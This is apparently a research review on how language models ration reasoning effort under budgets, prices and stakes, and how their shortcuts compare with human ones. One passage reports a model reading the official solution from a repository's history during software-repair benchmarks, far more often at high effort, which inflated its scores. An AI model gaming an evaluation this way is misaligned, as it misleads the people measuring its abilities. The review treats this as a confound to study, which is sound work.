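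In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with nine kinds of puzzle and newer models, including GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and DeepSeek V3.2. Accuracy still fell sharply beyond a certain difficulty, and longer reasoning didn't reliably help. The researchers take a sudden collapse as a sign of brittle shortcuts, but a small, constant error rate can also produce one. By their formula, a model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time would solve an 8-disk puzzle in 77% of attempts, a 10-disk puzzle in 36% and a 12-disk puzzle in under 2%. In that case, more thinking would help only if it caught the mistakes.

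Another recent model, GPT-5.2, showed no sign of stopping early. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) reports that it was nearly perfect on several tasks that require reasoning, such as finding the majority symbol in a list, and that its token use grew in proportion to problem size. On tasks that models could do without reasoning, such as finding the largest number, they didn't write more as the list grew. This is good evidence that GPT-5.2 adjusts its effort to the work a problem needs. But because it could solve these problems, the experiment doesn't show whether it would stop early on one it couldn't solve.

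## Do models respond to budgets, prices and stakes?

GPT-5.2 wrote more as the problems got larger, but an agent with no reason to economise would do the same. A stronger test is to keep the problem the same and check whether a model thinks less when the price of thinking is high and more when the stakes are high. The effort setting that developers already offer looks like a price.

### Who decides how much a model thinks

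Anthropic's *Effort*, a guide for programmers who use the company's Claude models, lists five effort levels: low, medium, high, xhigh and max. Most Claude models default to high, while Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 default to medium. The level affects the model's reply and its tool calls (requests to run a command, for example) as well as its reasoning. Anthropic describes it as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget".

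Anthropic's *Steering thinking* explains that, within an effort level, Claude judges on each request whether reasoning would improve the answer and how much to do. At low effort it skips reasoning on simple tasks, and even at max it may answer some requests without any. Users don't set a number of thinking tokens, but they can cap the total output, reasoning and reply together, and the model never writes past the cap. Wu and colleagues give the usual argument for varying effort, which is that the same allowance for every question wastes tokens on easy ones and leaves too few for hard ones.

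Several parties therefore share the decision about how much a model thinks. The developer trains the model and sets the default, the user picks a level and a cap, and the model distributes the effort. A provider can also add a router, a program that chooses a model or a level for each request. But the model can't tell from a level's name what a token costs the user, or how much accuracy the user would give up to save one. Anthropic also warns that the same level produces a different amount of thinking in Claude Sonnet 5.5 than in Sonnet 5, so a level isn't a stable unit of effort.

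Developers also produce effort levels in different ways, and *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes several of them. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to follow a keyword that sets the level. Software interrupts Qwen3's reasoning when it reaches a budget, so the model does not ration its own thinking. The developers of Kimi K3 penalised it in training for exceeding a token budget set for each problem. Thinking Machines Lab trained Inkling with an effort value that can be any size and a penalty for every token. This method comes closest to the theory, because a model trained this way can learn how to behave under many different penalties per token.

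### What more effort buys

Sun and colleagues ran eight models at several effort levels on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions, 89 command-line tasks and 44 software repairs. On the last two sets, the model works as an agent, issuing a command, reading the result and issuing another until it treats the task as done.

More effort usually raised accuracy. On the mathematics tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna was right 75.7% of the time at low effort and 96.7% at xhigh. The researchers then compared costs on only the tasks that a model had solved at every effort level, where more effort couldn't improve accuracy. The average cost of these tasks at higher effort reached as much as 42 times the lowest-effort cost, though most increases were much smaller. From low to xhigh, GPT-5.6 Sol's cost rose 2.5 times on the command-line tasks and 4.5 times on the software repairs.

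Sun and colleagues conclude that effort behaves more like a fixed multiplier than a limit that the model adapts to the task. The always-solved tasks can't establish this by themselves, because even a perfect agent thinks more about easy problems when the penalty for thinking falls. A good response is to increase effort most where it helps most. If the penalty per sample falls from 0.05 to 0.01, for example, the sampling agent should go from one sample to three on an easy problem, and from one to eleven on a middling one.

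One result does suggest that extra effort is poorly targeted. Sun and colleagues counted how often Claude Sonnet 5 described checking its own work on the command-line tasks. From the lowest effort level to the highest, the count rose from 6.6 to 12.3 per task on tasks the model passed at both levels, but only from 4.3 to 5.5 on tasks it failed at both. Much of the extra checking was therefore on tasks the model had already passed at the lowest level.

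Higher effort can also change what an agent does. In the original version of the software repairs, the project's history sometimes contained the official solution. GPT-5.6 Sol read the solution on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at xhigh. It solved 61.4% of the tasks at low and 77.3% at xhigh, but when the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, it solved 59.1% at both effort levels. With only 44 tasks, the test could have missed a modest benefit from higher effort, but much of the apparent gain probably came from looking up the answer.

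### Why agents multiply the cost

Hu and Wang found that the effort setting barely changed the number of tokens used on short arithmetic. In the software repairs, the difference comes from the number of calls to the network. On tasks that were always solved, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 14.7 calls per task at low effort and 28.4 at xhigh, and every call has to process the history of the task so far. If each call adds the same amount of text, *n* calls process n(n + 1)/2 portions of it. Fifteen calls process 120 portions and 28 calls process 406, or 3.4 times as many. The model's actual input charges rose from $0.17 to $0.60, about 3.5 times.

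The remaining charges, for reasoning and other output, rose from about $0.10 to $0.64. Higher effort roughly tripled these charges per call and nearly doubled the number of calls.

When a model does a sum, it answers in a single call, has no files to inspect or tests to run, and has little to add once it has worked out the digits. Hu and Wang tested different models, so the comparison is imperfect. Tools can't be the whole explanation either, because effort made a large difference to Luna's accuracy on competition mathematics, which it also answered in one call. Effort probably makes more difference when the model has more left to try.

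Cutting reasoning can make an agent more expensive to run because it takes more actions. On the command-line tasks that were always solved, Luna needed 21.5 calls with reasoning switched off, compared with 5.4 at low effort, and cost 4.6 times as much.

### Choosing before the work or after a failure

Sun and colleagues also let models choose their own effort level from the description of a task. The instructions warned that "Thinking longer costs more money and more time" and asked for the lowest level that would still solve the task. The models' choices were not consistently better than random ones. This gives little support to the idea that models can judge the value of thinking, but the test was hard because the model had to choose without attempting the task, and usually did so at low effort. A chess player, by contrast, can start on a position, see that it is dangerous and slow down.

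A much simpler policy worked better. It starts at the lowest effort and tries again at the highest only if an outside check rejects the first answer. The researchers calculated from their recorded runs that this matched or beat constant top effort for every model on every set of problems. The median saving was 25.3% on the mathematics, 41.5% on the science questions and 15.5% on the corrected software repairs. On the command-line tasks, all eight models solved more, but four cost more.

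The success rate can't fall under this policy, because a task counts as solved if either attempt succeeds. The saving is less certain. If a low-effort attempt costs *c*, a top-effort one costs *C*, and low effort solves a share *p* of the tasks, the average cost is

c + (1 − p)C.

Trying low effort first, and retrying at top effort only the tasks that fail, costs less on average than starting at top effort when *p*, the share of tasks low effort solves, is greater than *c/C*, the cost of low effort divided by the cost of top effort. If low effort costs a quarter as much, it has to solve more than a quarter of the tasks. The true threshold is probably higher, since tasks that fail at low effort tend to be expensive at top effort too.

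To find out how much of the benefit came from having a second try, Sun and colleagues compared three retry policies on another set of 113 programming tasks. The table gives the share of tasks solved and the average cost per task.

| Model | Low, then low again | Low, then top | Top, then top again |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.8%, $0.03 | 57.1%, $0.31 | 70.6%, $0.43 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 34.7%, $0.61 | 64.6%, $1.69 | 72.0%, $2.38 |
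| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.6%, $1.69 | 76.8%, $3.80 | 79.9%, $6.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.8%, $3.81 | 59.0%, $10.99 | 64.2%, $17.61 |
| GLM-5.2 (high and max only) | 52.7%, $4.78 | 57.5%, $5.50 | 61.5%, $6.14 |

The best policy depends on the stakes. For Sol, moving from two low attempts to low-then-top costs $2.11 more per task and solves another 17.2% of tasks, so it pays if a solved task is worth more than about $12. Starting at the top costs a further $2.25 per task and solves another 3.1%, so it pays only if a solved task is worth more than roughly $70. The user has to make this calculation, because the model has no information about what the task is worth. The policy also needs a reliable check, which many users lack.

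The price also differs between users. At xhigh effort, running Sol on a software repair that was always solved cost $1.24 on average. For a user who sits idle while the model writes, and whose time is worth the average American wage, the total is $4.62.

### Six problems and one budget

When several problems share a token budget, using a token on one leaves fewer for the others, even if no price is stated. In *R³-Bench*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested models on contests with a shared budget. Each contest had three easy problems, two medium and one hard. Difficulty was graded by how much three reference models wrote on each problem. There were 50 contests each in olympiad mathematics, competitive programming and abstract puzzles, and each model tried every contest five times. The instructions stated the budget and asked for as many right answers as possible.

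The budget was either 20% or 80% of what the same model used without a limit. In the version without tools, it covered output tokens. In the agent version, it covered only commands that compute something, such as running a program, so reasoning in text didn't count toward it.

The researchers also gave each model every problem on its own, five times at each of five budget sizes, and used the results to build two baselines. The first divides the budget equally. It counts a problem as solved if any of the 25 solo runs found the answer with no more than a sixth of the contest's budget. The second, which they call the oracle, tries all 46,656 ways of giving each of the six problems one of the five budget sizes or nothing, and keeps the best one that fits the budget. The table shows average scores out of six, without tools, across the three subjects.

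| Model | Own score, 20% budget | Oracle, 20% budget | Own score, 80% budget | Oracle, 80% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.99 | 3.69 | 3.30 | 4.78 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 2.57 | 3.57 | 3.86 | 5.00 |
| GLM-5.2 | 1.38 | 2.82 | 2.05 | 3.33 |
| Hy-3 | 1.72 | 2.92 | 3.28 | 4.24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.58 | 1.50 | 2.23 | 2.89 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.07 | 3.10 | 3.13 | 4.20 |

Across both versions, the oracle was ahead in 71 of 72 comparisons and tied in the other. With the 80% budget and no tools, dividing the budget equally also beat some models' own policies. The paper's abstract puts the number at three of the six models, but its results section lists four: DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen3.7-Max, GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8.

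Both standards overstate how well the alternative would do. A model that solves a problem once in ten tries has a 93% chance of at least one success in 25, so equal division could receive full credit for a problem that the model nearly always gets wrong. Luck also inflates the oracle's score. If a model's true success rate were 50% at every budget size, the best of five observed rates, each from five runs, would average about 75%. The oracle is also based on having all these results in advance, which no real agent could. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 ran with their thinking switched off, which made their budgets tiny. At the 20% level, GPT-5.5 had 36 tokens for six abstract puzzles.

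The effect of problem order is better evidence of bad rationing. The problems were in random order, so an agent that could recognise the ones needing little output would start with those, wherever they appeared. Instead, every model was less accurate on the sixth problem than on the first at both budget levels. With the tight budget, the first problem took between 20.5% and 52.9% of the output, depending on the model, compared with an equal share of 16.7%.

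Ten readers also went through the records of 18,000 contest runs to see whether models changed their plans sensibly. They counted a change of strategy only if the model had adopted one approach, observed something new, and then revised its target, method, order of work, checking or use of the budget. To count as resource-rational, the change also needed an explicit link to feedback, difficulty, cost, expected value, the chance of success or other uses for the remaining budget. The readers had to quote the passage that showed it.

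In the agent version, four models made a substantive change in 38.5% to 63.4% of runs, while Hy-3 and GPT-5.5 made none. Across both versions, only DeepSeek-V4-Pro made a resource-rational change in more than half its runs. These rates are hard to interpret as a measure of rationality because a model whose first plan works has no need to change it, and a model that changes course without writing down why gets no credit. Only one person read each run, so nobody knows how often two readers would have agreed.

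In one run of a programming contest, another DeepSeek model had ten commands for six problems. It used all ten to write, repair and test a program for one easy problem, failed to solve it, and never attempted the other five. When given one problem at a time, it had solved four of those five with two commands each. Each repair was a reasonable response to the last error, but the model never compared making another repair with using its remaining commands on a different problem.

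Wang and colleagues then tested whether simple rules could help. With the 20% budget, three models had to make one paid attempt at every problem before trying any problem a second time. A second rule added a limit on repeated checks of an unchanged answer. At least one of the two rules improved the average score in six of nine combinations of model and subject. In programming, both rules helped all three models, and the first raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score from 2.60 to 4.10. This is the study's strongest evidence that models ration badly, because it comes from new runs with the same model and budget and doesn't rely on hindsight.

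The rules had mixed effects in mathematics and abstract puzzles. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because programs give clearer feedback than mathematical arguments do. Another possible explanation is the size of the budgets. These models had seven or eight commands in programming, enough to try every problem, but only two or three in the other subjects. The number of commands may not have mattered much there anyway, since DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 4.48 in mathematics with both two and eight commands.

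A larger budget didn't fix the misallocation. The readers classified the problems that the oracle would have allocated budget to but the model missed. For GPT-5.5 as an agent, 66% of these misses under the tight budget happened because the model used the budget on other problems. Under the larger budget, 55% happened because the model started a problem and stopped before submitting an answer. An agent that responded well to the larger budget would have kept working on some of those problems.

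### Stating what an answer is worth

Neither study tested whether models think more when more is at stake. Every problem in R³-Bench was worth one point, and Sun and colleagues recorded only success or failure. They came closest to stating a price when they warned models that thinking costs money and time, but they gave no amount and didn't test instructions without the warning.

Anthropic suggests similar wording to its customers, such as a reminder that thinking adds delay and should be used only when it will meaningfully improve the answer. It warns that the effect can depend on the exact phrase, and that asking Claude Haiku 5.5 to answer without deliberating doesn't reliably reduce its thinking. If mentioning delay reduces thinking only in some wordings, the reminder works more like an instruction than like a tradeoff between delay and a better answer.

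The evidence on people is more direct. In the bus experiments, people adjusted their estimates more when they were penalized for errors and less when they were penalized for time. Researchers could test a model the same way by telling it the reward for a right answer and the charge per thousand tokens, and varying the two separately.

Raising the reward alone should lengthen a model's reasoning where more thought helps, but raising both the reward and the charge per token fivefold should leave the length unchanged, because only their ratio matters. A model that just writes less when it reads that tokens are expensive, or more when it reads that a question is important, would probably change its length even when both rise together. Inkling would be a natural model to test first, since it was already trained with a charge on every token.

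## Do models take the shortcuts people take?

Besides writing less, an agent can save effort by switching to a method that takes less work, as people do when they stay close to an anchor instead of working out an estimate from scratch. If models save effort the same way, they should choose such methods when the full calculation would be long, and make the mistakes those methods produce.

### Testing pairs or eliminating them

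In the puzzles from Hu and colleagues, the solver uses a record of trials to find the two variables that determine an outcome. It can check one pair of variables at a time against every trial, or go through the trials one at a time and cross out every pair that each trial contradicts. In the worst case, the work for both methods grows with the number of trials times the square of the number of variables. But crossing out pairs takes more memory, because the solver has to keep track of every remaining pair instead of just the one it is checking.

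Hu and colleagues gave 3,000 of these puzzles to two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 and a version of Qwen3, and to their ordinary counterparts. Another language model classified the method used in each response, and it agreed with human labels on 86 of 100 test cases. With three variables, which make three pairs, the models mostly tested pairs. As the number of variables rose towards sixteen, which make 120 pairs, they moved towards elimination. They moved less when the rule was exclusive-or (the outcome occurs if exactly one of the two variables is on) or its reverse. Under these two rules, DeepSeek's models shifted moderately, while Qwen's kept testing pairs almost every time.

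Hu and colleagues call this resource rationality. They argue that elimination is worth its load on memory only when each trial removes many pairs, which can't happen with exclusive-or. They also call the resource rationality emergent, because nobody had rewarded the models for saving computation.

The arithmetic supports only part of this explanation. Suppose eight of sixteen variables are on in a trial. If the rule requires both variables to be on and the outcome occurs, the eight variables that were off are ruled out, leaving 28 of the 120 pairs. If the outcome doesn't occur, 92 pairs remain. Under exclusive-or, 64 pairs remain if it occurs and 56 if it doesn't. On average, about 60 pairs remain under exclusive-or and 77 under the other rule, so exclusive-or eliminates more. But the 28 pairs are easy to record as a list of eight variables. The 64 pairs each combine a variable from one group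 of eight with a variable from the other, and every further trial splits the groups again. The models may avoid elimination under exclusive-or because the remaining pairs are hard to keep track of.

Hu and colleagues didn't measure how many tokens each method takes on the same puzzle, so nobody knows whether the AI models were choosing the method that takes fewer. The best statistical model predicted the choice from the number of pairs, the number of trials and the interaction between them. Its pseudo R² was 0.16, where 0 means no better than using the average rate and 1 means perfect prediction. The number of pairs alone gave 0.147. The AI models clearly responded to the size of the puzzle, but most of the variation in method is unexplained, perhaps partly because the statistical model left out the type of rule.

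The study also has no human participants, so it can't show that people switch in the same places. Models might have learned the method of elimination from worked solutions to puzzles with many suspects. Hu and colleagues suggest that long traces could reflect trouble keeping track of information rather than a decision about effort. Researchers could settle part of this by telling a model which method to use and recording tokens and accuracy for both. They could then check whether the model picks the method that uses fewer tokens when it isn't told which to use.

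### Rules and imagined negotiations

Moral decisions also allow cheap and expensive methods. Contractualism is the view that people should act on terms that everyone affected would agree to under fair conditions. Working out those terms can take a lot of thought. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, propose that AI systems should apply simple rules in ordinary cases and simulate a negotiation when the extra work is worthwhile. One way to write this is to choose the method *m* that maximises

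E[∏ Δu<sub>i</sub>(x<sub>m</sub>) − C(m, x<sub>m</sub>)].

Here x<sub>m</sub> is the arrangement the method arrives at, Δu<sub>i</sub> is person *i*'s gain from it compared with having no agreement, and C is the cost of using the method. The symbol ∏ multiplies everyone's gains together, so an arrangement that leaves one person with no gain scores zero before C is counted, however much the others gain.

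Levine and colleagues wrote 240 dilemmas for an imaginary AI agent. In one hard dilemma, a research assistant could use a mistake in a shared drive's permissions to read a colleague's file and help win a $1 million grant. In the matching easy case, the file holds confidential genetic data and the assistant wants a date for a footnote. The researchers gave the dilemmas to R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 and o4-mini with four different instructions.

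| Instruction | Tokens used | Accuracy on easy cases | Accuracy on hard cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just answer yes or no | Few | Nearly perfect | Noticeably lower |
| Apply simple rules | Few | Nearly perfect | Low |
| Simulate a negotiation | Most | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect |
| Choose rules or negotiation | In between | Nearly perfect | In between |

Models that could choose between using a rule and negotiating mostly used rules on the easy cases and negotiated more often on the hard ones. But they had been instructed to use a rule if the case was standard or the stakes were low, and to negotiate if the case was unusual and the stakes were at least moderate. The result shows that models can recognise such cases and follow a policy for saving effort, but not that they would adopt the policy on their own.

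The yes-or-no instruction comes closest to an unprompted choice because it named no method, though it still told the models to answer in one word. The scoring also favoured negotiation, because Levine and colleagues defined the right answer as the one that benefits everyone, which is what the negotiation instruction asked for. That answer was to break the rule in every hard case and keep it in every easy one, so a model that always kept the rule would score 0% on the hard cases and 100% on the easy ones. A better test of spontaneous rationing would present the dilemmas without prescribing a method or limiting the length of the answer, then raise the stakes and see whether the models change how they decide.

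### Two explanations for a shared mistake

When a person and a model both take a shortcut and get the wrong answer, the model may have been saving effort, or it may have learned the mistake from text that people wrote. If it was saving effort, the mistake should become more common the less the model is allowed to think. If it was imitating people, the mistake should also appear where the shortcut saves nothing. A model might also do both, learning a shortcut from people and then using it mainly when it has no room to reason.

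In *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023) gave 455 people and ten OpenAI models questions that invite a quick wrong answer. In one, a colony of bats doubles in size every day and fills a cave in 60 days, and respondents had to say when the cave was half full. The tempting answer is 30 days, but the right one is 59.

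The smallest models mostly failed to understand questions with a tempting wrong answer, and gave that answer less than 5% of the time. The largest GPT-3 models gave it 70% to 90% of the time, compared with 55% for people. The figure dropped to 15% for ChatGPT-3.5 and 0% for ChatGPT-4. Most of ChatGPT's answers included written steps, but these don't seem to explain most of the improvement. When Hagendorff and colleagues demanded the shortest possible answer without an explanation, version 3.5 did about as well as before, and version 4 fell only from 95% to 88% correct.

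The newer models had therefore learned better first answers. An older model could learn them too, as seven solved examples raised its accuracy on the doubling questions from 12% to 92%. Telling it to use algebra helped less. Tempting wrong answers fell from 80% to 29%, but correct ones rose only from 5% to 28% because it made other mistakes. Too little thinking was only part of the reason for these human-like errors.

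### Mistakes that change with reasoning effort

The game in *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* gives better evidence of saving effort. The player chooses between baskets of prizes with hidden values and usually gives up two points to reveal a value. In some rounds, the default is the basket with the most prizes. People chose that basket 51% of the time when it wasn't the default and 88% of the time when it was. GPT-4o, o3-mini and two other models took the default every time, while several stronger reasoning models were statistically indistinguishable from people.

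GPT-5 took the default 99% of the time at minimal effort. At medium effort, all three models in this part of the study took it less often than people did, but the extra reasoning was expensive. Even at the same effort level, Gemini 2.5 Pro cost about three times as much with a default as without one.

Taking the default was often a good choice. With a default on offer, nearly all the models earned between 175 and 179 points and people earned 175, while even GPT-5 averaged only 167 without one. An agent for which thinking took a lot of effort could reasonably accept the default without thinking further.

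In other rounds, the game suggested a basket at random and revealed one of its better prizes free. GPT-5 at minimal effort took the suggestion 64% of the time when it came at the start, but only 13% of the time when it came after a first choice. People took it 35% and 25% of the time. Accepting an early suggestion saves the work of searching, and refusing a late one saves the work of reconsidering. With more reasoning, GPT-5's difference between early and late suggestions shrank to a human level. Many older models accepted 42% to 77% of late suggestions, dropping a choice they had already made. A habit of going along with suggestions explains this better than saving effort does.

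Faithful imitation of people doesn't fit these results well, since a model that imitated people would accept about 88% of defaults, not all of them. The models still accepted defaults more often than people after seeing twelve examples of human play. Researchers could test whether the models are economising or merely compliant by independently varying the price of revealing a value and the quality of the default. An economising model would rely more on a decent default as the price rose and would abandon a bad one, while a merely compliant model would accept both. The models' searches already give some reason to doubt that they economise, since at the same prices GPT-3.5 Turbo revealed almost nothing and GPT-4o Mini often uncovered entire rows or columns.

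Less reasoning doesn't always lead models to make the same mistakes as people. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition*, tested 46 people and a broad range of models on a game with four buttons. One button shows red 90% of the time and the other three 50%. The player tries buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with some buttons blocked in each round, and must then name the 90% button.

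Relative to an untried button, each red result makes a button 1.8 times as likely to be the unusual one (0.9 divided by 0.5), and each green result makes it a fifth as likely. A button with two reds and a green is therefore less likely to be the unusual one than an untried button (1.8 × 1.8 × 0.2 = 0.65). People identified the unusual button about 61% of the time, and the best model, GPT-5 mini, did about as well. The top quarter of people did about seven percentage points better.

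More reasoning helped the models to use the evidence but barely improved their choice of which buttons to try. To see why, Guiomar and colleagues fitted a model of memory to the choices:

h<sub>t</sub> = (1 − β)h<sub>t−1</sub> + Δh<sub>t</sub>.

h<sub>t</sub> is the evidence the player has accumulated by round *t*, and Δh<sub>t</sub> is what the latest result adds. A player with β = 0 gives every result its proper weight. With β = 0.2, a result from five rounds ago counts for only a third as much as a new one. A negative β makes early results count too much. At low effort, gpt-oss-20b had a negative β, and in one game it continued to favour its first candidate after the evidence had turned towards another. At high effort, its β was close to zero and it changed its mind when it should have.

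More reasoning moved the models closer to skilled people by making them more accurate, which is different from sharing a shortcut. Simple imitation doesn't explain the resemblance either, since the best reasoning models matched people better than models that researchers had fine-tuned on records of human choices. To test for a shared shortcut, the researchers would have to hurry people and see whether they became stubborn or forgetful in the way low-effort models do. The game can't show when a player would choose to stop gathering evidence, because it fixes the number of rounds and doesn't penalize players for using them.

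### A human bias that most models lack

Learning from human text doesn't guarantee human mistakes. In *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026) compared more than 20 models with 48 students on problems in which two independent causes can produce the same effect, as when rain or a sprinkler wets a lawn. If the lawn is wet, rain is less likely if the sprinkler was on than if it was off. People underestimate this difference. They also tend to think one cause is more likely when told the other is present, even when they know nothing about the effect.

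When the students already knew that the effect was present, learning that one cause was also present lowered their estimates of the other cause's probability by about 10 percentage points. Most models lowered theirs by considerably more, and most treated the causes as independent, as stated in the problem. They did not reproduce the bias of the people whose writing they had learned from.

Some of the human "bias" may come from people reading the question differently. Suppose each cause is present half the time, always produces the effect, and is the only thing that can. Once the effect has occurred, the probability of one cause should be 100% if the other is absent and 50% if it is present, a fall of 50 points. If instead each cause works only 60% of the time and something unmentioned produces the effect 30% of the time, the correct fall is about 15 points. Dettki and colleagues found that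 people allowed more for unmentioned causes than most models did, and the researchers acknowledge that the instructions didn't say whether to consider any. But independent background causes can't explain why people treated the two stated causes as connected.

Irrelevant text in the prompt made many models more like people in both respects. They gave less weight to the alternative cause and connected the two causes more often. Writing out their reasoning largely restored their original pattern. This suggests that limits on processing can produce human-like errors, but the researchers didn't test people with such text. A fuller experiment would give the irrelevant text to both people and models, tell them that no other causes exist, and vary how long they have to think.

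### When coffee cools and stew does not

Models match people much more closely on everyday problems. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 142 people and 46 models short scenes and asked which of two words completed them. In one scene, coffee is on the table and someone turns on the stove. 79% of people correctly said that the coffee gets colder. When the researchers replaced the coffee with stew, fewer than 1% said that it gets colder. Language models were sensitive to similar changes. The model that matched people best, Gemma 4 12B, had a correlation of 0.89 with human accuracy across types of problem.

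In a second group, people who got a question wrong the first time had nearly four times the odds of getting it wrong again, and they wrote justifications for their wrong answers, so they weren't just guessing.

Studdiford and Lupyan favour explaining such errors by pattern matching, in which the whole scene calls up a familiar response, over sound reasoning under limits of time and memory. To examine this in models, they looked at attention heads, the parts of the network that carry information between words. Some heads responded mainly to irrelevant content, such as coffee or stew, and others to the relation that determines the answer. Switching off the content heads reduced the match with people far more than switching off the others. It also reduced the models' accuracy more, so general damage to the models may explain part of the weaker match.

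The experiment shows how the models produce human-like answers, but not why they produce them that way. Pattern matching may be a low-effort method that both people and models use because it usually works. The researchers asked the models for only the missing word, and for the open models they compared the probabilities of the two answers, so those models couldn't reason in writing. DeepSeek R1 got 90% right, compared with 71% for people, and its answers matched theirs less closely. More thinking might explain this, but R1 differs from Gemma in many other ways.

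Researchers could ask a model the same questions with and without written reasoning, and ask people those questions with and without pay for accuracy. If written reasoning and pay both shrink the gap between answers about coffee and stew, saving effort probably contributes to it. Researchers could also further train a copy of the model on text in which stews often stand on tables and cool. If the gap then shrinks even when the model answers without written reasoning, the error depends on associations from its training text.

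Evidence from logic problems makes it less likely that saving effort explains everything. In *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (2024), Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues found that people and models both tend to call an argument valid when its conclusion is believable. In the Wason task, where people choose which cards to turn over to test a rule, those who took longest did better, but mainly when the rule described a realistic situation. Content therefore mattered more to the slowest people, although they had presumably made more effort. This comparison is only suggestive, because people chose their own pace and the slowest may have differed from the others in ability. The larger models did better than people on the Wason task and made different mistakes.

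### Separating economy from imitation

Changing a model's effort can show when it uses a shortcut. To find out where the shortcut came from, researchers would have to change the training text as well. They could train small models from scratch, half of them on text that contains a particular human shortcut and half on text without it, and penalise half of each group for using tokens. If the shortcut appeared only in models trained on text that contained it, whether or not they were penalised, imitation would be the better explanation. If penalised models developed it without that text, the pressure to save effort would be enough to produce it. The maze-solving network learned when to plan without any human text, so the second result is possible, at least for simple systems.

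A cheaper experiment could use existing models and a newly invented task with two equally accurate shortcuts. One would be familiar from human writing but save few tokens, and the other would be unfamiliar but save many. The model would need enough practice to discover both. As the penalty for each token rose, a model that was economising should switch to the unfamiliar shortcut, while one that was only imitating people should keep using the familiar one.

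## Does the resemblance grow as systems improve?

Most studies of trace lengths and shortcuts test a few models at one point in time. The three views differ most about later systems that are better than the ones tested. Developers improve systems by finding new training methods, building larger networks and running them more cheaply, and each of these changes could make models either more or less like people.

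### Copying a stronger model's traces

Many small reasoning models learned to reason by distillation from a larger one. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the likeness to people survives distillation. The team includes both researchers behind the study of effort settings. They compared six models trained on DeepSeek R1's reasoning traces (1.5 to 70 billion parameters) with ordinary versions of the same models. The human response times came from six of the tasks that de Varda and colleagues used.

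| Models | Average correlation with people's times | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, the teacher | 0.64 | 97.2% |
| DeepSeek V3, not a reasoning model | 0.56 | 95.9% |
| Six smaller models, ordinary versions | 0.53 | 85.7% |
| The same six after distillation | 0.34 | 90.0% |

The distilled models were more accurate than the ordinary ones but less like people. They wrote about as much as R1 overall but divided it differently among problems. Hu and colleagues found that, within a task, the distilled models' trace lengths correlated with R1's at 0.32, no better than the ordinary versions' did (0.39).

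They argue that imitation gives every token equal weight, so a student model learns filler as readily as the decisive step, whereas reinforcement learning keeps a long chain only if it led to a right answer. This is plausible, but they go further and conclude that human-like effort emerges from reinforcement learning. Their own table fits poorly with that claim, since V3 and the ordinary small models reached 0.53 or more without learning to reason in this way. They also describe R1 as judging whether more effort is worthwhile, although the reward DeepSeek published for R1-Zero includes no penalty for effort.

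Their "Linear Inflation Law" cannot explain the drop either. They found that distilled models used about 2.44 times as many tokens per unit of accuracy as the ordinary versions, and concluded that distilled models lengthen everything by the same factor. But if a model multiplied every trace by 2.44, traces of 100 and 300 tokens would become 244 and 732, and the second would still be three times as long. The correlation uses logarithms, so it depends only on such ratios and would not change. The distilled models must also have changed which problems got more tokens.

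The size of the drop is uncertain. The researchers counted only the reasoning trace for the distilled models, but the whole response for the ordinary versions. A whole response may restate the question, which would make its length track people's reading times. They also used one trace per problem, which tends to understate a correlation, so some of the apparent difference between the distilled models and people could be noise. Still, the result shows that accuracy and likeness to people can move in opposite directions. If developers keep making cheap models by distillation, the most widely used models could become less like people as they improve. To counter this, Hu and colleagues suggest training distilled models only on traces that reached a verified answer, or using the teacher's traces as a starting point for reinforcement learning.

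### Larger networks

The evidence on model size is thin and mixed. In Hu and Wang's tests, the correlations with people's times ranged from 0.24 to 0.87 for gpt-oss-20b and from 0.27 to 0.91 for gpt-oss-120b, depending on the task. The larger model's advantage was very small, though it also showed more clearly the human pattern of difficulty with carrying. On Arthur's stories, the larger model matched people better in both the gpt-oss pair and the Qwen3 pair. However, the smaller gpt-oss model reached the larger one's single-run figure once Arthur averaged the smaller model's runs. The larger model may have matched people better only because its traces vary less in length, which can't be determined without averaging the runs of both models.

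An older line of research on reading points the other way. It uses surprisal, which measures how unexpected a word is to a model:

surprisal = −log<sub>2</sub> p(word | earlier text).

Surprisal measures how hard a word is to predict. A word with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. People read surprising words more slowly. Davidson summarises two findings from this research: surprisal predicts reading times better as language models improve, but larger models trained on more text depart from this pattern. One possible reason is that a very large model is trained on so much text that it can predict rare names and facts that still slow a person down. These findings show that a likeness can grow with capability for a while and then stop growing. The same reversal need not occur in reasoning traces, because surprisal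 doesn't measure how long a model reasons.

The six models Davidson tested ranged from a version of Qwen 3.5 with 9 billion parameters to closed models such as o3. All six matched people closely across combinations of slurs, with correlations from 0.72 to 0.88 even without the pairs that used the same slur twice. A large effect of model size on this match therefore seems unlikely. The models differed much more in how strongly they reacted to a shared slur, which lengthened the small Qwen model's reasoning traces the most and Gemini 2.5 Pro's the least. These models also differ in their training, so size may not be the reason.

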